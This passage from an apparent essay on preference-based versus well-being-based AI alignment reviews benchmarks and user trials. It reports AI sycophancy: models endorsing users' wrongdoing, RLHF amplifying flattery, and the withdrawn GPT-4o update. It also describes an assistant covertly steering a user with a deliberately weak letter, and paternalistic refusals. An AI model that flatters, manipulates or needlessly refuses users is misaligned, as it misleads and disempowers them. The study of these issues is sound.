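*Positive Alignment* (May 2026) defines positive alignment as the development of AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Its authors work at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, and wrote in a personal capacity. The support must suit the context, allow for different ideas of the good life and be "user-authored", meaning that people decide for themselves what the system should help them become. It must also be "polycentric", with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. The paper contrasts this with "negative" alignment, which aims to prevent harm, since a system could pass every safety test and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it.

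The paper defends not choosing one theory of well-being by pointing out that virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This is often true, but virtue and happiness can conflict. When honesty makes someone unhappy, an AI system has to favour one or the other, and the paper's list of theories provides no way to choose between them.

The technical suggestions cover most stages of development:

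- **Data:** include more examples of considerate discussion and of ethical traditions from many cultures, generate synthetic examples where real ones are scarce, and build filters that can tell moral depth from mere politeness.
- **Training:** score traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately instead of merging them into one number, and use records of very long interactions, so that a model can learn when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with a user's stated long-term goals.
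- **Memory:** keep track of a user's goals over time and give her long-term projects priority over impulsive requests.
- **Evaluation:** follow real users over time, and test how models reason about moral dilemmas instead of checking only their final answers.

Separate scores would address a weakness of RLHF, whose reward model compresses everything into one number. But a developer choosing between two replies must still decide how to weigh honesty against helpfulness. The filter has a similar problem, because someone has to define moral depth before a program can look for it. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't report trials of these proposals, so the case for them is still mostly theoretical.

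### Benchmarks for flourishing

A few groups have tried to score models on well-being. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the technology company Gloo. The benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. By the paper's breakdown, about 69% of the questions have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of knowledge. For example, the health questions include some on anatomy, and one relationships question asks for the best definition of a social institution.

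The other questions ask for advice, such as what to do after damaging a neighbour's property. Language models acting as experts grade the replies using 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. A reply that earns 26 of the possible 32.5 points scores 80 out of 100. Harmful replies score zero, as do useless ones that only decline to answer. The models judging other dimensions also grade a reply if they find it relevant to theirs, so advice on retirement savings can earn marks for suggesting a talk with the family.

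The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, so one low score pulls it down. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, all now old, with 72. Hilliard and colleagues had set the threshold for strong alignment at 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

The grades for advice may be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve, yet the judges gave its health advice 88%. o3 answered 78% of the questions correctly and received 92% for its advice. Either good health advice requires surprisingly little medical knowledge, or the judges reward replies that sound supportive. Hilliard and colleagues planned to compare the judges with human experts but had not yet done so. They also acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require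 following them over time.

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, created the HumaneBench test (Rumage 2025). According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, it tests 15 models on 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image, for qualities including honesty and respect for the user's attention. Each model is tested under its normal settings, with instructions to put well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. Other language models judge the replies. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up under that pressure. The result helps show how assistants might behave if a company told them to disregard users' well-being,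 but it is weaker evidence of how much good they do without such instructions.

Serious problems often develop over a long conversation, which single questions can't reproduce. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* describes tests of ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. Domain experts helped define which behaviours count as beneficial or harmful, and human experts reviewed the results, which is a better check on the grading than using another language model. But because the users are simulated, this benchmark, like the other two, measures how models behave and not how they affect people's lives.

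### Who decides what is on the list

Scores on the Flourishing AI Benchmark also depend on who chooses the dimensions. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, treated religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. o3 scored 43 on that dimension. Without it, o3's overall score would have been about 78 instead of 72, a difference as large as the gap between o3 and the models that tied for fourth place. Many religious people would call a list without faith incomplete, while many others would object to marking an assistant down for leaving faith out. It is hard to say who has the authority to decide for both groups.

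One reply is that the theories agree on most of what matters in practice. VanderWeele chose his main domains because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. Health and friendship also usually bring pleasure, and almost any list of what is good for a person includes them, along with freedom from pain. An assistant can therefore warn a user that two medicines are dangerous together without first deciding which theory is correct. This reply seems right for a large share of everyday requests.

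*Positive Alignment* also names values that recur across cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life, but concedes that some traditions rank certain values below collective stability or institutional authority. It would let communities adapt models to their own values, so that a parent could buy a package of settings for home schooling from an educational charity. This spreads the authority more widely, but somebody still sets the limits on what communities may choose, and the child has no say in which package the parent buys.

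The theories disagree about a lonely user who is happy with an artificial companion that she believes loves her. A hedonist may see nothing wrong if the happiness lasts. A desire theorist will say that she wanted to be loved and isn't, and a list theorist will say that she lacks a friend. They also disagree about goods that a person feels nothing for, such as Dana's evenings at the opera.

People who agree on what is good for a person can still disagree about how to weigh those goods against each other. Suppose Dana scores 6 for finances and 6 for friendships, and a distant job would change these to 10 and 3. By the ordinary average, she should take the job, because it rises from 6 to 6.5, but by the geometric mean she should stay, because it falls from 6 to about 5.5. An assistant that advises her using such scores needs one formula or the other, and agreeing that money and friends are both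 good for her doesn't determine which.

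## Trials that compare what users prefer with what helps them

Benchmarks score what a model writes, so researchers have to follow its users to find out whether they end up better off. Several teams have now done so. The most useful trials measure both how much people like an assistant and something that may matter to them later, such as loneliness or damage to a friendship, and the two measures don't always agree.

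A gap between liking and benefit can have at least three explanations, which call for different remedies. Suppose Dana prefers the fierce letter, A, to the letter with the warning, B. She may have forgotten the bonus, in which case a reminder would change her mind. She may remember it and still want A tonight, but wish next month that she had sent B. Or she may always be glad she sent A, even though she lost money and two friends because of it. Those losses count against A only if money and friends are good for her regardless of what she wants.

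A trial could separate these explanations by asking people for the same judgement three times and also measuring an outcome:

| Explanation | Prefers at first | Prefers after learning the facts | Prefers months later | Does better with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A | B | B | B |
| Present wants conflict with later wants | A | A | B | B |
| Wants differ from the good | A | A | A | B |

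Each of the main chatbot trials provides data for only some of these columns. The best evidence on how missing information affects users' ratings is still the study by Liang and colleagues, in which shoppers rated a chatbot again once they knew what they had bought.

### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the ninth, the control, talked about a hobby. The eight groups used versions of GPT-4o that differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for concrete advice, and whether the model had access to the participant's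 survey answers.

All participants answered questionnaires about mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers into a single well-being score. About 95% returned for the follow-up.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% still followed it. The share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had access to personal information.

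The advice didn't improve well-being any more than talking about a hobby did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Personal information helped slightly, but only enough to bring people level with the hobby group.

When Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better, the people with problems gave answers no higher than the hobby group's, which matches this result. The trial therefore shows that people act on advice that does little for their well-being, but not that they overrate it. People who followed the advice did feel better than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The advice may not be the cause, since someone who is ready to change her life may both follow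 advice and feel better for other reasons.

Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little. A single conversation is also unlikely to change a score that includes sleep and physical symptoms. Suppose Dana asks how to request shorter hours, follows the advice and gets the shorter hours. She has what she wanted, but her score may barely change. A desire theorist would first ask whether people solved the problem they came with, but none of the trial's main outcomes measures this.

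Luettgau and colleagues also found no signs of harm. In every group, about 6–8% of people crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and without it 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The participants were members of the general public having one short conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for months.

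*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justifications were bad. High rates of following advice therefore don't mean that people accept any advice they are given.

### Sycophancy and unrepaired quarrels

Research on sycophancy shows the sharpest contrast between what users like and what helps them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack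 of bins unfortunate.

The models sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models' average was 48% higher. Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of 51, 47 and 48, so it probably means a gap of 49 percentage points.

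These figures are less precise than they look, for two reasons. The researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions. They also chose Reddit posts that the community had condemned, so a model could disagree with the community only by being more lenient.

The three experiments that followed tested how such replies affect people. In two, 1,605 Americans imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had decided against them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply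 in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

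Participants preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply and 50% after a sycophantic one. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

An important weakness of the real-quarrel experiment is that neither version of the chatbot weighed the case on its merits. According to the instructions in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version had to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unjustified and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the second version condemning people unfairly. For the imagined disputes, Reddit's verdict gives some reason to think that an apology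 was due. Nobody judged the real quarrels independently, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Missing information could explain much of this gap. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and many participants described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. At the end of the live experiment, they told everyone that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. A second rating at that point would have tested the explanation directly. The experiments can't show whether participants' preferences conflicted with what they wanted later, because the experiments ended the same day and measured intentions to repair a relationship, not whether anyone repaired it.

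### How training on approval produces flattery

RLHF can produce sycophancy even if no developer wants it. If raters like agreement slightly more than criticism, a reward model that predicts their choices will give agreement a slightly higher score. Training amplifies the difference, as it did with Dana's two letters. If raters choose the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons, and the model is equally likely to flatter or not before training, the best-scoring model will flatter the user about 60% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.5 and 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

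Preference-based training would reduce flattery if raters disliked it. *Positive Alignment* describes such training as technically neutral between systems of values. Flattery becomes likely when people give ratings immediately, enjoy agreement and can't see the harm it will do, as in the ratings that Cheng and colleagues observed. They didn't train a model on those ratings, so their experiments support the claim that people rate agreement highly, but not the claim that training on such ratings produces flattery.

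OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

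OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode shows that user approval can influence development twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release the result. A company that never trained on ratings could still end up with a flattering assistant by repeatedly choosing whichever version users preferred.

The withdrawn update wasn't the only sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update. Their preprint lists GPT-5, a later model, among the systems tested, but an average over 11 models doesn't show how it compares with GPT-4o. *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 paper, compares the two more directly. Experts rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on warmth, on whether they would seek its advice again, and on every other measure except sycophancy. This suggests that reducing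 sycophancy may make a model less popular.

The same experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Reddit as the standard. Cheng and colleagues do so for many of their cases, though they report similar results with other human judges. An adviser can be better than a Reddit commenter on most questions and still be too reluctant to tell people they were wrong.

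### Warmth that wears off

A single rating can't show whether people keep liking an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

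The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived experience and interest in the user. They added or subtracted multiples of that direction while the model wrote its replies, which gave five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned people to emotional or political conversations, and varied whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

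Averaged over the month, people rated the friendly versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on 100-point scales, but no more helpful. Moderately friendly versions did best, and very friendly ones put people off. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people found the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the long-term appeal of friendliness nearly threefold.

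The same people rated the chatbot 20 times, so this is good evidence that present and later preferences differ. But the preference for the friendly versions only weakened, and after a month people still found them somewhat more engaging.

Attachment followed a different course from enjoyment. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with friendly versions were 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month, while their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. People who had emotional conversations relied more on the chatbot than people who discussed politics, although they rated it about 4 points less helpful. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use.

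They interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a distinction from research on addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Heathwood's desire theory is consistent with that result, since he holds that getting what she wants benefits a person only when it genuinely attracts her. The evidence of growing attachment is weaker than the evidence of declining enjoyment, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and it is fairly normal to be sad that something is ending.

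The trial doesn't separate what users want from what is good for them. Participants never learned any facts that might have changed their preferences, and a month may be too short for someone to regret becoming attached to a chatbot. Friendly versions also made the system seem more like a friend and less like a tool. If the experience changed what people wanted from an assistant, their later ratings aren't a neutral check on their earlier ones, a problem that Carroll and colleagues describe in theory.

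### Loneliness and heavy use

In another four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use" (compulsive use with bad consequences).

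The comparison between randomly assigned groups is mildly reassuring, because the version people used most didn't have the worst outcomes. People used the engaging voice the most, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and 0.11 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

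The comparison between light and heavy users is more worrying. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness could have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for someone who might have become lonely after a breakup in the second week and turned to the chatbot for company.

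Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

This trial compares what people chose with how they fared if we treat time spent as a revealed preference. Time spent is a poor measure of preference here, because the researchers required a minimum amount of use and people may keep talking to a chatbot out of habit. The researchers also didn't tell participants about the link with loneliness and then ask whether they wanted to cut down. Someone who said yes would differ from someone who knew the risk and thought the company was worth it. The trial can't separate the three explanations, although high scores for problematic use suggest that some people may act against their own wants.

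### Clicks, stated wishes and treatment

Social media companies often rank posts using clicks and replies instead of ratings. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, based on users' opinions of the posts in each. The engagement ranking amplified angry and divisive posts, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected.

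What users click on or reply to can differ from what they say they want. An angry post, for example, may get a reply from someone who would rather not have seen it. A platform could narrow this gap by ranking posts by what users say they want, without any theory of what is good for them. This would probably reduce hostile content, but might also show people more posts that favour their own political side. Neither clicks nor stated wishes can show whether that would make their lives worse. The Facebook deactivation experiment went further by measuring how people felt after they stopped using the service.

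Users sometimes like what helps them. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI guide led participants through a procedure meant to reduce unwanted memories of a distressing experience. The memories became less frequent, and participants rated the guide 4.41 out of 5 on average. These conditions are close to ideal for trusting users' approval, because participants knew what they were trying to achieve, nearly everyone would want it, and the guide had a narrow task. But the average rating doesn't show whether the people who liked the guide most also benefited most, which a developer would need to know before training on those ratings.

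Products designed for well-being may help people more than the general-purpose chatbots in most of these trials, but people with a stake in such products often help to test them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, at several institutions. Three of the six authors work for or advise the company behind the app, but the other three, who declared no conflicts of interest, led recruitment and data collection.

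### What an outcome scale assumes

Every outcome measured in these trials reflects some view of what benefits people. Loneliness is the least controversial, since hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all have reasons to consider it bad for people.

Time with other people is a more disputable measure of benefit. Suppose someone goes out less after getting a chatbot because she never enjoyed parties and no longer needs them to fill an evening. Her score for socialising falls, which a list theorist may count as a loss, but on a desire theory she is no worse off. Willingness to apologise is even less closely tied to a person's own benefit. If Dana insulted a colleague, she may owe him an apology even if making it does her no good.

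A desire theorist can therefore accept all of these results, just as Heathwood can accept that the fierce letter would be bad for Dana overall. Someone who wants to hear that she won an argument usually also wants to keep the friend she argued with, and her rating of the reply reflects only the first desire.

A trial would count against the desire theory only if it included people who know the facts, still prefer A months later, have no stronger desire that A frustrates, and yet do worse on the scale. Even then, a desire theorist could reply that the scale leaves out what those people care about. An assistant might produce the same pattern by changing what its users want, as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example does to Bob. Researchers could check for this by recording users' hopes for their own lives before and after the trial, and comparing any changes with those in a randomly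 chosen group that never used the assistant.

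## Whether to learn preferences or what is good for people

Developers who have read these trials still have to decide whether to train on more data about what users say they prefer, or to build a measure of how well users' lives go and train on that. Most will probably use some of each, so they will have to decide which should prevail when the two conflict, as they do if Dana reads the warning about her bonus and asks for the fierce letter anyway.

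### The case for preferences

Dana knows things about her life that no developer does, such as how her manager has treated her and whether a friend has half promised her another job. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even an ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere for her good have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. An assistant that has learned how resigning usually turns out relies on that kind of presumption.

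A guess about what someone wants is also easier to contest than a judgment about what is good for them. If an assistant guesses that Dana wants a polite letter, she can correct it, and her answer nearly settles the question. If it recommends the polite letter because a model of well-being scores it 7.1 and the alternative 6.4, she would have to dispute the model, which she probably can't see.

The developer's theory of the good may also be mistaken or shaped by its own interests. A company that sells subscriptions has a motive to conclude that talking to its assistant every day is good for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even developers with declared social aims have to raise capital, and they expect an attempt to build one impartially benevolent AI to end in a "tyranny of creator values". *Positive Alignment*, which argues for AI that supports flourishing, acknowledges that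 designers can hide moral assumptions in such a system, push users towards a narrow set of values and call the result benevolent.

These arguments are strongest for choices that depend on taste or private knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based alignment, see little wrong with it for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much extra cost they would accept for better quality. The arguments are weaker when a choice depends on facts the user lacks. The worry about self-serving companies applies to both sides, since a company can profit from users' impulses as easily as from a theory of their good. That worry is a better reason to let outsiders inspect the target than to choose a particular one.

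### The case for the good

An assistant can earn approval without helping anyone. In the sycophancy experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to repair a quarrel. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way this can happen, in which an assistant suggests options over a long conversation and the user accepts some of them. Afterwards it is hard to tell which preferences she already had and which she just went along with. She may be satisfied because the assistant understood her or because it persuaded her.

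Rankings leave out people's reasons, and Edelman and colleagues say that organisations then remove even more information. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

A developer who sticks to preferences still relies on a theory of value. The developer can't ask about every pair of options, and choosing which ones to ask about reflects a view of what matters. For example, to find out whether someone cares about integrity, a developer might ask whether they would tell a hurtful truth or keep a difficult promise. The developer needs some idea of what integrity is to come up with those questions.

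### Why more ratings may not help

Companies can collect millions of ratings cheaply, whereas following people for months is slow and the results are noisy. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a type of reply benefits people. Individual ratings scatter around their average, and *variance* measures that scatter. The average itself may also differ from the truth, and that difference is the *bias*. For the average of n independent ratings, the expected squared error is

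error = bias² + variance / n

More ratings shrink only the second term. In a hypothetical example, ratings overstate the benefit by 1 point on average, with a variance of 0.25. A well-being measure taken a month later has no bias, but its variance is 2.25 because many other things affect well-being in that time. The last column shows the results if the well-being measure instead has a bias of 1.2.

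| Observations | Error of ratings | Error of well-being measure, no bias | Error of well-being measure, bias 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.46 |

With one observation, ratings are a better guide than the unbiased measure. The two are equally good with two observations, and the unbiased measure is much better with 100. But if that measure instead has a bias of 1.2, ratings are better at every sample size. With enough data, the choice depends almost entirely on which has the larger bias.

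To measure either bias, a developer has to compare the data with the true benefit, and so has to define benefit first. Suppose Dana rates letter A at 8 out of 10 tonight, and its later score, based on her savings and friendships, is 3. Her rating is 5 points too high if benefit means financial security and friends, but if it means getting what she wants tonight, her rating is exact and the later score is 5 points too low. Collecting more of either kind of data won't show which definition is correct.

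Once developers adopt an account of what is good for people, they can measure the bias in ratings. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study initially rated the assistant trained on immediate ratings about 1.1 points higher than they did later, but their ratings of the one trained on hindsight ratings barely changed. So the bias isn't fixed, and training on ratings can make it worse by rewarding whatever raters misjudge.

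Combining measures helps most when they err in opposite directions. If users overrate a reply by 1 and a clinician underrates it by 1.2, the average is off by only 0.1. If the clinician instead overrates it by 1.2, the average is off by 1.1, which is worse than using the users' rating alone.

### Giving some feedback more weight

Hausman treats a choice as evidence of welfare when the person choosing has true beliefs, is competent and is focused on their own good. A developer who accepts these conditions should give more weight to ratings from people who meet them, because those ratings are likely to have little bias as a measure of welfare.

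Suppose users' ratings have a bias of 0.1 on the length of a letter and 1 on advice about resigning. For each question, the developer has 100 ratings and 100 results from the unbiased well-being measure, but doesn't know in which direction the ratings err. A standard method weights each source by 1 divided by its expected squared error. Ratings then get about 64% of the weight for length and 2% for resigning.

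When a rating fails one of Hausman's conditions, the kind of failure also suggests how to respond. If Dana lacks a fact, the assistant can tell her and ask again. If she can't judge whether a medical explanation is accurate, a doctor's opinion should count for more. If she likes the fierce letter because it will hurt her manager, her rating still shows what she cares about, but it is poor evidence of what is good for her.

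People may also have no settled preference to report. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain, and suggests uncertainty as one reason choices and preferences don't always match. A developer who forces an undecided rater to pick A or B records her uncertainty as a preference. Letting her answer "I can't say" would avoid this.

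If a company weights users' preferences by how competent it thinks they are to judge their own lives, it gains much of the power that defenders of preferences fear. It is safer to give less weight to everyone's preferences on certain kinds of question. For example, a developer can treat every user's first reaction to financial advice with caution without deciding that any particular user is a bad judge.

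### Informing, asking, refusing and steering

Even if a developer knew that reply B was better for Dana, it wouldn't follow that the assistant may impose it on her. *Paternalism* means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good without her consent. Any account of benefit could motivate paternalism. An assistant might block the letter to protect Dana's friendships, or to satisfy the desires she will have next week. Someone who thinks friendship is good for everyone can still believe that people have a right to neglect their friends.

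An assistant that thinks Dana is making a mistake has at least four options:

| Response | Example | Effect on her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | mention the 4,000 euros and write the letter | she has one more fact |
| Ask | "Tonight, or after the month ends?" | she has to pause briefly |
| Refuse | decline to write the letter while she is angry | she has to write it herself or go elsewhere |
| Steer | write a deliberately feeble letter | she chooses without knowing what the assistant has done |

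Informing Dana is the easiest option to defend, but it can turn into steering if the assistant lists six risks of resigning and none of the advantages, even if everything it says is true. Asking respects her decision unless the assistant repeats the question so often that it obstructs her. A refusal is at least open, so Dana can object or use another tool, but that helps her little if one assistant handles all her correspondence. A refusal also isn't always paternalistic. If the letter threatened her manager, the assistant would be refusing in order to protect him.

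Steering is the hardest to justify because Dana can't contest something she doesn't notice. A rough test is whether the assistant could tell her what it was doing without spoiling the effect. A warning about the bonus passes this test, but a deliberately weak letter doesn't. *Positive Alignment* also warns against systems that steer people in opaque ways or treat well-being as one quantity to maximise. Its main concern is who chooses the goals, and it doesn't conclude that an assistant should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not.

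### Guidance that a user has authorised

The same paper distinguishes guidance that a user has consented to from "technocratic imposition". With consented guidance, the user authorises the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her longer-term goals. With technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, and the paper's approach would allow this.

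On this view, whether the assistant wrongs Dana by holding her letter until morning depends on who chose the delay. If she asked it in January to hold angry messages overnight, it is following her instructions. If the developer switched on the delay because studies show that people regret late-night emails, the delay is an imposition, however good the studies are.

The distinction is harder to apply once Dana changes her mind. Suppose she tells the assistant to ignore what she decided in January and send the letter now. If that cancels the arrangement, it protects her only when she has forgotten about it. If she can't cancel it tonight, the assistant follows her January decision over her current one, although she may have learned something since. She could agree in advance that a cancellation takes effect after eight hours. That seems reasonable for a resignation letter but could be dangerous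 for an emergency message asking a friend for help, so the arrangement has to specify what it covers.

Consent also has to be fairly specific. Someone who accepts terms of service that promise to "support your well-being" hasn't knowingly agreed to have her letters held back. The optional long-term mode that Anderson and colleagues propose is better in this respect because users choose it. But many people never change their settings, so whoever sets the default makes the decision for them. If the assistant itself persuaded Dana to authorise the delay, her consent has the same weakness as any other approval it has won from her.

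### Norms for social roles

Some researchers think that developers shouldn't train a system to maximise either preferences or well-being. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" and divide it into four theses, each of which they criticise:

| Thesis | Main objections |
|---|---|
| People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences | People make systematic errors, and may have no complete ranking of options that serve different values |
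| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't show which preferences are acceptable |
| A system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences | Her preferences change, and they depend on context and on other people |
| A system aligned with many people maximises their combined preferences | Comparing people's gains needs a separate justification, and no likely developer has the incentive to serve everyone impartially |

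A defender could answer that the theses are useful simplifications. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They don't claim their arguments are decisive, and they accept that a system that stays uncertain about what people want, as in Russell's assistance games, may avoid some of the dangers of maximising. They would still use preferences as evidence of people's values, but not as the system's target.

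They propose a set of norms suited to the system's role as the target. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It gives her lasting values more weight than a passing request, and it may try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger. Reply B comes close to this ideal.

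They want everyone a system affects to help negotiate its norms. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their preferences favours building it, but a negotiated norm might give copyright holders a veto. Norms can also differ between systems that work side by side. Nurses and physicians follow the same principles of medical ethics, but in Li's example, nurses may focus on holistic care and patient advocacy while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A developer who pools their preferences could lose that difference.

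An advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about well-being may still agree that an assistant should mention the bonus and then write the letter.

But negotiations can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This has the same weakness as coherent extrapolated volition, because nobody can check a prediction about an agreement that never took place. They also suggest that people can each use their own system when it has little effect on others, which is sensible for many everyday uses.

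A more serious difficulty is that general-purpose AI assistants are too new to have settled norms. A lawyer will often send the letter a client insists on, a doctor may refuse a treatment a patient demands, and a friend might hide Dana's phone until morning. All of them could be acting well in their roles. To decide which of them an assistant should resemble, we need to know what assistants are for, and the obvious answer is to benefit their users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have no definitive list of norms and say society will have to decide. Their proposal can limit what an assistant does in the meantime, but anyone who writes the norms will still need some account of benefit.

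### Richer models of values

Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, object to written principles as well as to bare preferences. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. All three fit the instruction, and nothing in it determines which is right.

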